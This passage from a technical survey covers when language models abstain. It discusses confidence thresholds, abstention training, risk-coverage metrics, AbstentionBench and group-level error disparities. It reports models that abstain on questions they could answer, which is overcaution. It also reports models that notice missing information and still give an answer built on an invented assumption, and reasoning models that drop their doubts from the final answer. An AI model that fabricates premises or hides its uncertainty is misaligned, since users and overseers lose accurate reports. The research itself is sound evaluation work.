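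No single penalty suits every use, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. In February 2026 they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA this way, with thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. When the penalty for an error was 1 point, stating it raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, but Gemini 3 Pro's only from 0.43 to 0.46.

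The adjustments were too small. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the model's answers were wrong, even though the prompt told it to answer only if it was more than 75% confident. Newer models have replaced these four and may do better, but a developer who writes "answer only if you are 95% sure" in a prompt should still measure how many of the model's answers are wrong.

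The same experiment shows how ordinary grading by accuracy can lead a team to reject a useful fix. The model answered each question twice, and the system abstained if the model judged the two answers inconsistent. This cut Grok 4's accuracy from 49% to 36% when no penalty was stated, but raised its score from 0.22 to 0.26 when the stated penalty was 1.

### Prompting, thresholding and training

The easiest way to get a language model to abstain is to offer the option in the prompt. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, added two sentences telling Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to answer a question if the given information was sufficient and to abstain otherwise. Its abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 74.8%, while its accuracy on answerable ones hardly changed (90.6% to 90.3%).

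The results are less impressive when the model has to judge its own knowledge. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, then repeated them with a fifth option for abstaining. The second time, they told it that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it answered all 1,000.

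A confidence threshold would probably have done better with the same model. On a separate set of questions, a right answer from GPT-4o had a higher confidence score than a wrong one about 90% of the time. If that also held for these 1,000 questions, at least 80% of the 434 answers with the highest confidence would have been correct.

For a language model, the confidence score can be the average probability of the words in the answer, or the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be true. Another method samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, which researchers call semantic entropy. A developer with access to the model's internal states can train a probe on them, as Davidov and colleagues did for maths problems.

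The third method trains the model to abstain. R-Tuning finds training questions that the model can't answer and fine-tunes the model to reply "I don't know" to them. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1.

### Does training teach a model when to abstain?

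As with SelectiveNet, training may reduce errors by improving the model's answers rather than its choice of when to abstain. The trained model may also abstain more often. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* by setting the original model's abstention threshold so that it answered as many questions as the trained model.

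Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong when it answers them all, and each method then withholds 300 answers. If a threshold withholds 250 wrong answers and 50 right ones, 150 errors remain among 700 answers, or 21.4%. A trained model might also abstain on 250 questions that the original got wrong, and correct 35 more errors than it introduces. Its error rate is then

(400 − 250 − 35) / 700 = 16.4%.

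The trained model does better here, but only because it answers better. It is no better at choosing which questions to skip.

Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions the original model had got wrong. The share was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, but only 59.5% for one on plain word probabilities. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from correcting more wrong answers than it introduced.

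They then trained the models for accuracy alone, with no reward for abstaining, and put a threshold on a probe's confidence score. The table gives average error rates on the questions the models answered. Coverage is the same within each row but differs between rows.

| Abstention training | Error rate after that training | Threshold on the original model | Threshold after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
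| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, a later reinforcement-learning method | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The threshold method only narrowly outperformed TruthRL. It had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL, but its average advantage came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B, and it did slightly worse on the other two. All three models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to much larger ones.

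The stronger argument for a threshold is still that the developer can change it without retraining. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three rewards for abstaining, and coverage changed by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. If the screener's reviewers can handle only half as many cases next month, retraining may not change coverage enough. But the developer has to refit the probe after any further training, because accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals.

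These comparisons need an answer key, and contested questions don't have one. If the developer again counts every verdict on a contested question as an error, a probe might learn to give such questions low scores, but the model's ordinary confidence would not change.

### Changing abstention with one example

Training a model to abstain may take much less data than these methods use. Li and Gu changed the behaviour of Qwen3 models with a single maths problem, in which the solver must find the cost of a payphone call without being given the initial rate per minute.

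They made a frozen copy of the model and gave it the two-sentence instruction to abstain on unanswerable questions. The original model, without the instruction, wrote 32 attempts at the payphone problem. At each word, the method compared the probabilities that the model and the copy gave to every possible next word, using a measure called reverse KL divergence:

sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the model's probability for a word and *q* is the copy's. Suppose the model has a 0.8 chance of inventing a rate and a 0.2 chance of stopping, while the copy has the reverse. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln 0.25, or about 0.83. It falls to zero when the two agree. Li and Gu made ten updates to reduce it, without telling the model the right answer or that the problem was unanswerable.

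The test used 744 questions in maths, history and science, some of them from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should abstain from answering. The figures are for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
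| Training on 1,120 mixed examples | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Training on 672 unanswerable examples | 83.4% | 89.1% | 1.2% |
| Training on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

The gain in abstention depended on the missing information. When Li and Gu put the initial rate back into the payphone problem and trained on that version, abstention stayed at 45.8%. Five short prompts without numbers, each describing a situation with too little information to decide, produced an average abstention rate of 76.7%.

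The result is remarkable, but the claim that "one example is enough" needs some qualification. Training on the single problem worked only slightly better than training on the 672 unanswerable ones, and it caused more than twice as many false abstentions. The choice of example also mattered. Li and Gu ranked 599 candidates by how much the model and its instructed copy disagreed at the start, and the two lowest-ranked problems produced almost no improvement. The payphone problem ranked only 541st, so this score would not have picked it in advance. On the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, putting the instruction in the prompt worked better.

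For the screener, this kind of training looks most promising when a description leaves out a fact, such as whether the colleague agreed to have her mail read. A model that has learned to detect missing facts could still give a verdict on a contested question, because the description may be complete.

### Does confidence drive the abstentions?

A model could abstain because its confidence is low, or because a question resembles, in topic or phrasing, ones it learned to answer with "I don't know". Abstentions would be a useful guide to likely errors only in the first case.

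Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence in each answer before giving it the option to abstain. This confidence was a far better predictor of later abstention than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The shift was gradual, so it answered some questions with confidence well below 77% and abstained on others with confidence well above it.

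To test for a causal effect, the team changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to the abstention option and 25 on which the preference was weak. They then subtracted the average activity on one group from the average on the other to get a direction for confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of new questions when they pushed its activity towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence.

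This is good evidence that something inside the model controls its abstentions, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer. The team chose the two groups partly by how likely the model was to pick the abstention option, so the push may have changed that likelihood directly. The GPT-4o result avoids this problem because the confidence scores came from a run with no abstention option, but it is only a correlation. Together, the two results make it likely that confidence influences abstention.

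Confidence can cause a model to abstain without being a very accurate guide to whether its answer is right. As the push went from low to high, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, but its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The additional answers must have been right about half the time, compared with a quarter for guessing among four options.

The prompt's wording also had a large effect. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases with a threshold of 100%, which no confidence can exceed. Seven of the 20 still produced abstentions on at most 80% of the questions.

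### When the option attracts the model

Adding an "Unknown" option can itself cause abstentions. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three small commercial models logic problems whose answers were all either true or false. When "Unknown" was available, the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. When the researchers removed the option and asked the same models the questions they had skipped, the models got about 66% right.

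The models probably knew about a third of the answers to the questions they had skipped. Guessing between two options is right half the time, so if they knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest, their accuracy would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. An accuracy of 0.66 gives a *k* of 0.32. Accuracy varied widely across models and problem sets. On one set, GPT-5.4-nano was right on only 52.5% of the questions it had skipped, which is hardly better than guessing, so most of those abstentions were reasonable. The highest accuracy was 83.4%, which implies that the model knew about two-thirds of the answers.

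Whether these abstentions lowered the score depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, answering the skipped questions at 66% accuracy would have earned 0.32 points each. With a penalty of 3, it would have lost 0.36 points each, so skipping them all was better than answering them all. A threshold that could pick out the known third would do better than either approach.

When Ling and colleagues replaced the answer option "Unknown" with the irrelevant words "Triangular" and "Cerulean", the abstention rate changed by no more than 6.2 percentage points. Moving "Unknown" within the list changed the rate by at most 4.1 points. But the models' choice also depended on the question, since they chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time when it was the correct answer.

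The effect was small on four-option questions, where the models chose the extra option at most 7.4% of the time. Those questions mostly tested knowledge and came from different datasets, so the number of options may not be the reason. Still, the screener has only two verdicts, so it is more like the true-or-false problems. In the one model family tested at several sizes, the larger models were much less prone to the effect.

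Training a language model to abstain can make it abstain far more often, even on questions that have answers. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) trained versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, a very small model, to decline questions about people when the context gave no basis for an answer. Rath then gave them science questions that all had answers, with "Cannot be determined" added as an option. On the ARC-Challenge question set, the untuned model chose that option 7.1% of the time, while a version tuned on pairs of preferred and rejected answers chose it 86.5% of the time.

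Other versions learned from ordinary examples of declining. One of them got 75% of an easier set of science questions right when it had to answer. When "Cannot be determined" was among the choices, it chose that option 95% of the time and its accuracy fell to 4%. It could still answer the science questions, but it had learned to choose that option whenever it appeared. Mixing the formats of the training examples prevented this, but the resulting version did not keep the original model's correct abstentions either. A developer who adds "abstain" labels to the screener's training data should check for both problems.

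Some small models abstain on most questions without any extra training. The untuned 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM2 chose "Cannot be determined" on 93.4% of the ARC-Challenge questions.

Other models fail to abstain when they should. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers invented 200 species names and asked 57 models to classify them, with a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species. The models gave the right response 66% of the time and made up a classification 33.6% of the time, with rates of made-up classifications ranging from 0.5% to 92% across individual models. A model may therefore still abstain too often or too rarely when the prompt offers a way to abstain.

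### Models that detect an impossible question and answer it

A model may have the information it needs to abstain and still give an answer. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied maths and code questions with no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In models from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, one direction in the internal activity separated these questions from answerable ones before the model began writing. Pushing the activity along that direction raised or lowered the chance that the models would point out the problem, while pushing it along random directions had no such effect.

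The direction was almost unrelated to the one that controls refusals of harmful requests, so training a model to refuse more harmful requests may do little to improve its abstentions. Teaching a model to abstain also seems to have little effect on those refusals. After Li and Gu's training, Qwen3-4B refused slightly more harmful requests than before (98.4%, up from 93.8%) and still refused none of the harmless ones.

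*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models can recognise flaws in unanswerable maths problems but often don't abstain. Li and Gu found that Qwen3-4B explicitly noted in its reasoning that something was missing or inconsistent on nearly four in five unanswerable questions. In 42.7% of those cases it gave an unsupported answer anyway, often after inventing an assumption to fill the gap. Training on the payphone problem cut that figure to 4.5%. A probe of the model's internal activity detected unanswerable questions about equally well before and after training, so the training seems to have changed what the model did with the information.

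A screener could fail in the same way if it noted that the description doesn't mention permission but then assumed that the colleague agreed and returned "acceptable". If the software keeps only the verdict, nobody will see the assumption. The developer could add a separate step that reads the reasoning and replaces any verdict based on an invented fact with an abstention. Liu and colleagues propose a similar remedy, which monitors the model for signs that it has detected the flaw and intervenes while it is still writing.

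Most of the evidence comes from questions with a definite defect, such as a missing number or an undefined quantity. Contested moral questions have no such defect, so these results give little reason to expect a similar internal signal for them.

### Testing whether abstentions reflect uncertainty

Before relying on an option to abstain, the developer can test whether the model chooses it because the model is uncertain or just because the option is available. The test needs completely described actions with agreed labels, some easy to classify and some hard, as well as actions that call for abstention.

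1. Remove the option. Rerun the labelled actions on which the model abstained, this time allowing only "acceptable" and "wrong". If the model was uncertain, its accuracy should be much lower than on the actions it chose to answer. With equal numbers of each label, doubling the accuracy and subtracting 1 estimates the share it knew. A hundred abstentions are too few for a precise figure, since 66 right answers out of 100 are compatible with a known share anywhere from about 13% to 51%.
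2. Reword it. Try "can't tell", "not enough information" and an irrelevant word such as "cerulean". The first two should produce abstentions on mostly the same actions. If "cerulean" does too, the model is responding to the presence of a spare option. That alone doesn't prove that it knew the answers, because one model in Ling and colleagues' study explained that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. The removal test can help to settle this.
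3. Move it. Put the option first, in the middle and last, and change its letter if it has one. An abstention that disappears when the option moves is a poor guide to uncertainty.
4. Include actions on which abstaining is always wrong, such as inventing a debt and billing a customer for it. Compare the abstention rate on these with the rate on actions that need an abstention. If the developer has tuned the model, run the original on the same actions to see whether tuning caused the problem.

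Here are invented results for two candidate screeners.

| Measurement | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains where it should | 81% | 88% |
| Abstains where it is always wrong | 2% | 38% |
| Accuracy on skipped actions once the option is gone | 55% | 83% |
| Estimated share of those it knew | 10% | 66% |
| Abstentions that remain when the option moves | 93% | 61% |

B does better than A in the first row, but it also abstains on more than a third of the clear cases, and it could have classified correctly about two-thirds of the labelled actions it skipped. A's abstentions are a much better guide to its uncertainty, so a developer can keep the abstain option in A's prompt. With B, the developer would do better to remove the option, ask for a verdict every time and set a threshold on a separate confidence score.

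## Measuring whether a system abstains well

Those tests show whether a model abstains because it is uncertain. A developer choosing between two screeners, or deciding whether one is good enough to use, also needs figures that count both wrong verdicts and abstentions. The most common ones assume that every question has a right answer, so they can mislead on moral questions.

### The risk-coverage curve

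Each threshold gives the screener one coverage and one selective risk. A risk-coverage curve plots these pairs for every possible threshold, with coverage along the bottom and selective risk up the side. The screener's three thresholds gave 15% risk at full coverage, 6% at 70% and 2% at 40%.

If the confidence score is useful, the curve falls from right to left, because the first answers the system withholds are mostly wrong. A flat curve means the score is unrelated to whether an answer is wrong. If the curve rises from right to left, the system is wrong more often when it is more confident.

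A developer whose reviewers can handle 30% of requests checks the risk at 70% coverage. One who can accept at most 2% errors looks for the highest coverage that stays within that limit, which here is 40%. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested six models on scientific claims and biomedical questions and found the risk-coverage curve more informative than accuracy. The models differed only modestly in accuracy, but withholding low-confidence answers cut errors substantially at moderate coverage.

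The area under the curve summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. Suppose a system gives five answers that, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Answers kept | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 40% |

The average of the last column is 0.197. If both wrong answers were at the bottom, it would be 0.13, the lowest possible for two errors in five answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) adds a starting point of 100% risk at zero coverage and joins the points with straight lines, which gives an area of 0.257 for the same five answers. Areas from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula.

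The area also gives great weight to the most confident answers, because an error there counts at every level of coverage. With 1,000 answers and the simple average, an error on the most confident answer adds about 7,500 times as much to the area as an error on the least confident. And the area includes levels of coverage that nobody would choose. If the screener has to answer at least half of all requests, a developer should compare only the right half of the curve.

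### Comparing systems at equal coverage

The risks of two systems can be compared fairly only when both answer the same share of the same questions. A screener with 4% risk at 50% coverage isn't necessarily safer than one with 6% risk at 80%, because the second might have only 2% risk if its developer raised the threshold until it also answered half the questions.

A system can attempt the right share of problems but choose the wrong ones. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of maths problems and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, compared with the 81.8% it would have got right by attempting everything. A version trained with reinforcement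 learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

### When a lower area means a better classifier

Phalod's study includes a clean comparison of two confidence scores. Qwen2.5-7B answered the ARC-Challenge questions, and Phalod ranked the same answers in two ways. One used the average log-probability of the words in the answer. The other asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "True". The second score cut the area from 0.364 to 0.143, and since the answers were identical, the whole improvement came from ranking them better. (The method is not reliable everywhere. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's answers to the same question ranked its right and wrong answers no better than chance.)

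When the answers differ, the area mixes two things. Suppose system A gets 30% of questions wrong but gives every wrong answer a lower score than every right one. System B gets 4% wrong and its confidence scores are random. B's curve is flat, so its area is 0.04. A's curve stays at zero up to 70% coverage and then climbs to 30%, which gives an area of

0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 = 0.050.

System B has the lower area under the risk-coverage curve, although its abstentions are no better than random and system A's are perfect. At 70% coverage, A makes no errors, while B gets 4% of its answers wrong.

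To separate the two, the developer can calculate the area for the same answers in random order and in the best possible order, then calculate how much of the gap between those areas the confidence score closes. For an error rate *e* and a large number of answers, the random area is *e* and the best is *e* + (1 − *e*) × ln(1 − *e*). A closes 100% of the gap and B closes none of it. The five answers in the table have an area of 0.197, compared with 0.40 for random order and 0.13 for the best order, so their confidence scores close about 75% of the gap.

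Scores that subtract wrong answers from right ones also combine knowledge with skill at abstaining. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on the *AA-Omniscience* index, well ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus on 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the lead mainly reflected accuracy, which was 14 points higher than the previous most accurate model's. Knowing more answers is valuable, but it doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro was better at recognising the questions it couldn't answer.

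### Counting questions that have no right verdict

If a developer leaves contested questions out of the test, the risk-coverage curve will not show how often the system gives a verdict on them.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which 70 have an agreed verdict and 30 do not. The system responds as follows.

| | Abstains | Answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed verdict | 22 | 48 (45 right, 3 wrong) | 70 |
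| No agreed verdict | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Four figures describe the result, and each answers a different question.

| Figure | Calculation | What it tells the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | 18/30 = 0.60 | How often the system abstains on questions that should get no verdict |
| Abstention precision | 18/40 = 0.45 | How many of its abstentions are on such questions |
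| Selective risk, agreed questions only | 3/48 = 6.25% | How often its verdict is wrong when a right one exists |
| Selective risk, all questions | 15/60 = 25% | How often a verdict is either wrong or should not have been given |

A seller could truthfully advertise an error rate of 6.25%. But someone who receives a verdict usually can't tell whether the question had an agreed answer, so the relevant error rate for them is 25%.

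A system can raise its recall by abstaining more. If it abstained on everything, it would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.30. If it abstained on a random 40% of the questions, its recall would be about 0.40 and its precision about 0.30, so a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.45 are better than chance, but not by much.

Despite the low precision, some of the other 22 abstentions may have been useful. If the system would have answered 11 of those questions wrongly, abstaining on them prevented errors, and 29 of its 40 abstentions were useful. Asking the 22 questions again without the option to abstain would show how many the system answers correctly, and only those count as over-abstention.

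Precision also depends on the mix of questions. If only 10 in 100 lacked an agreed verdict and the system behaved the same way on each kind, recall would stay at 0.60, but precision would fall to about 0.18. Selective risk on all questions would fall to about 12%. A test with many contested questions can therefore make abstentions look more accurate, and verdicts riskier, than they would be in ordinary office use. The developer should report the mix or recalculate the results for the mix expected in use.

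The count also depends on what the answer list contains. One test used by Abdaljalil and colleagues includes "not enough information" as a verdict, and their system can also abstain. That verdict counts towards coverage and can be right or wrong, while an abstention is neither counted towards coverage nor scored. Treating the two as the same would produce a different curve from the same responses.

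### AbstentionBench

The largest public test of this kind for language models comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. They ran 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. The unanswerable questions fall into five broad kinds:

- The answer is unknown, as with unsolved problems and future events.
- A detail is missing, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks how much of a drug to give it.
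- The premise is false, as in a question about how fast winged leopards fly.
- The answer is subjective, which includes moral dilemmas with no generally accepted choice.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.

The detailed results split missing details into those absent from the background and those absent from the question, which brings the total to six. The team created some of the maths and science questions by taking ordinary test items and deleting everything before the final question.

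Its main score is abstention recall, because precision was high for most models on most datasets. Larger models did hardly any better. Llama 3.1 had a recall of 0.66 with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion. The most discussed result concerns models given extra training to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
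|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from it by reasoning training | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1, made from it by reasoning training | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Recall fell by 20 percentage points in one pair of models and 28 in the other. The average drop, from only two pairs, is 24 percentage points, though the paper's abstract calls it 24%. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, scored 0.66, much like the ordinary models, but the study had no version of it without reasoning training for comparison.

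Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for checkable right answers trains them to give a definite answer to every question. Two other results fit this explanation. The models' reasoning often included doubts that were missing from their final answers, and letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy while its abstention recall stayed level or fell.

### How the AI judge scores a response

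People can express doubt in many ways, so a list of phrases such as "I don't know" would miss many abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues instead had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, read each response and output "Yes" or "No" for whether the response was an abstention. On responses the researchers had labelled themselves, the model was right 88% of the time. It found 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the responses it flagged were abstentions.

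By these figures, the judge also mistook about 9% of ordinary answers for abstentions. A model that actually abstained on 70% of unanswerable questions would score about 61%, and one that abstained on 40% would score about 39%. Such errors shrink the measured gap between two models, so they are unlikely to explain the drop after reasoning training. However, the researchers checked the judge only on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and it might make different errors on responses from reasoning models.

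The judge's prompt includes the label for whether the model should have abstained, along with a warning that the label may be wrong. A judge that relies on the label despite the warning will tend to find abstentions where they were expected, which makes recall look better. A developer who copies this method would be safer hiding the label from the judge.

The judge's definition is also too loose for the screener, because it counts a response as an abstention if the response presents several points of view or gives an answer with enough caveats. "People disagree about this, but it is acceptable" might therefore pass as an abstention, even though software acting on the last word would let the action through. The screener's judge should check only whether the response gave a verdict.

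### Do newer models still have this problem?

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested six families of small open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from a test of maths problems with a missing number. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, even when the prompt warned them that information might be missing. The non-reasoning versions showed the opposite pattern, though four of the six families drove that result. All the reasoning models abstained less accurately than the 83 people in a small comparison study.

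This seems to be a fault in the training rather than in reasoning itself. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information. A reward that penalised them for continuing past that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened their reasoning by 44%. The payphone training also improved abstention outside maths. Li and Gu found that Qwen3-4B abstained on 72.5% of unanswerable graduate-level science questions after this training, nearly three times as often as before.

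The evidence on larger models comes from narrower tests. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 instructions for a robot, each with an image. It reports that more reasoning effort lowered GPT 5.4's abstention rate and that model size made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, but on only 39.0% of the tasks.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight recent models answered multiple-choice questions on Arctic science with an option to abstain. Some of the models abstained often even when the right answer was on the list. ChatGPT Astra did so 63.0% of the time and the Claude models 36.1% to 48.5%, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol did so only 0.2% of the time.

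But abstention depended little on whether a right answer was available. When the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one, abstention rose by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. Astra had the largest increase, to about 74%. On an equal mix of both versions, its recall would be 0.74 but its precision only 0.54, barely above the 0.50 it would get by abstaining at random. Some of its abstentions on answerable questions may have been reasonable, because it might have answered wrongly, but it still mostly failed to distinguish lists with a right answer from lists without one.

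Gains are much larger on tests that penalise wrong answers. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67, compared with Gemini 3 Pro's 13 a year earlier, even though the new version dropped questions that had become too easy. Fable's accuracy is 79%, which together with its score implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong and the remaining 9% are partial answers or abstentions. It answered wrongly on more than half of the questions it did not get right, so most of its lead comes from knowing the answers.

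Artificial Analysis calls that last share, wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly, the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest, at 4%. The hallucination rate can differ greatly from selective risk. A model that got 5 questions in 100 right, got 7 wrong and skipped 88 would have a hallucination rate of 7/95, or 7%, and a selective risk of 7/12, or 58%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes just behind the two Geminis at 8%, probably because it rarely answers.

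The 2025 finding that reasoning models abstain less still describes small open models with ordinary reasoning training, and it fits what happened to GPT 5.4. The newest large models vary so much between developers that the finding is of little use as a guide to them. A developer has to test the particular model and measure precision as well as recall.

### Errors by group

All the figures so far are averages, and abstention can improve an average while leaving some people worse off. Suppose 800 of the screener's 1,000 test actions come from the head office and 200 from an overseas office. The totals below are unchanged, and the figures for each office are invented.

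| Threshold | All verdicts wrong | Head office | Overseas office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 90 of 800 (11%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| 0.8 | 42 of 700 (6%) | 12 of 600 (2%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| 0.95 | 8 of 400 (2%) | 1 of 380 (0.3%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the overall error rate by more than half, but the verdicts that the overseas office receives are no more accurate than before. Coverage for that office also falls to 50%, compared with 75% for the head office. Someone who saw only the second column would think the reject option was working well.

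In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that average accuracy rose on all five of their datasets as the classifier abstained more, but groups did not benefit equally. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the items raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell.

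Confident errors often come from a shortcut that the classifier learned in training. One dataset consisted of chest X-rays of patients with and without fluid around a lung. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have the fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need treatment. A confidence threshold removes only low-confidence answers, so it leaves these errors in place.

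Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the margin, which is the confidence score for a right answer and the negative of the confidence score for a wrong one. Confidence here starts at zero and has no upper limit. A threshold of 1 removes every answer with a margin between −1 and 1.

Suppose one group's margins form a bell curve centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier is right on 84% of this group, and applying the threshold raises its accuracy to 96% on the cases it still answers. For a group centred on 0.25, accuracy rises only from 60% to 68%, so the gap between the two groups grows from 24 points to 28. For a group centred on −0.5, accuracy falls from 31% to 18%, because the threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

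The 2020 paper's remedy was to train the classifier to be about equally accurate on every group before adding the threshold. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group. This remedy requires the developer to know each training example's group and to retrain the model.

### A separate error limit for each group

Salem and colleagues propose a method that sets a separate threshold for each group, without retraining. It replaces a single threshold, which often let errors exceed the limit when the mix of groups changed.

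The developer arranges the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below, and easy and hard questions within each subject at the bottom. For each group, the method looks for the most lenient threshold whose upper bound on the error rate is within the limit. The system starts with the smallest group that contains the question. If its confidence in its answer doesn't meet that group's threshold, or the group has none, it tries the next larger group, and it abstains if it meets no group's threshold. The method sets the larger groups' thresholds using only the questions left unanswered at the smaller groups, since these tend to be harder.

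Checking several groups requires the same correction as trying several thresholds, so it needs more data. If a 5% chance of failure is divided equally among five groups, the developer would need 44 error-free verdicts from each group to show that its error rate is below 10%, instead of the 29 needed when checking only one group.

On the ARC-Challenge questions, two of the three models tested stayed within the limit for every group in all 500 trials, but coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with one threshold. On a harder test, MMLU-Pro, one of those two models abstained on every question, and the other still slightly exceeded the limit in its worst group. When the groups did not separate easy questions from hard ones, the ARC-Challenge failure rate went back up to 11%, the same as with a single threshold.

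The method can protect only the groups that the developer has named, and it has to know which group each new question belongs to. It also limits errors without making the classifier more accurate on hard questions. With a limit of 10%, none of the three thresholds in the table would qualify for the overseas office, so the screener would probably abstain on every request from that office. That is better than giving wrong verdicts 30% of the time, but the overseas staff would have to wait for a person to review every request, while the head office would get most of its answers immediately. A developer who reports selective risk for each group should therefore also report coverage for each group.

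## Moral dilemmas with and without a way out

When a moral dilemma has no agreed answer, a developer can still compare the classifier with people. If many people hesitate over a choice but the classifier never shows uncertainty about it, its verdicts convey more certainty than the question warrants. But the result of the comparison depends heavily on which answers the test allows.

### Two patients and one kidney

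Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, made this comparison with nine language models. Each question described two patients by age, daily drinks before diagnosis and number of dependents, then asked who should get the only available kidney. The 14 pairs of patients came from an earlier experiment with people. The patients differed in one respect in nine pairs and in more than one in the other five. Each model went through the series 60 times.

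When respondents had to name a patient, minority answers made up 17.3% of people's responses but only 0.2% to 6.2% of a model's. This difference is weak evidence about hesitation, because people's answers vary mainly when their views differ. One person who answered the same question 60 times might be as consistent as a model.

Adding a third option, flipping a coin, gives a better test. People chose it at a fairly even rate across the pairs, while the models hardly chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still far less often than people did.

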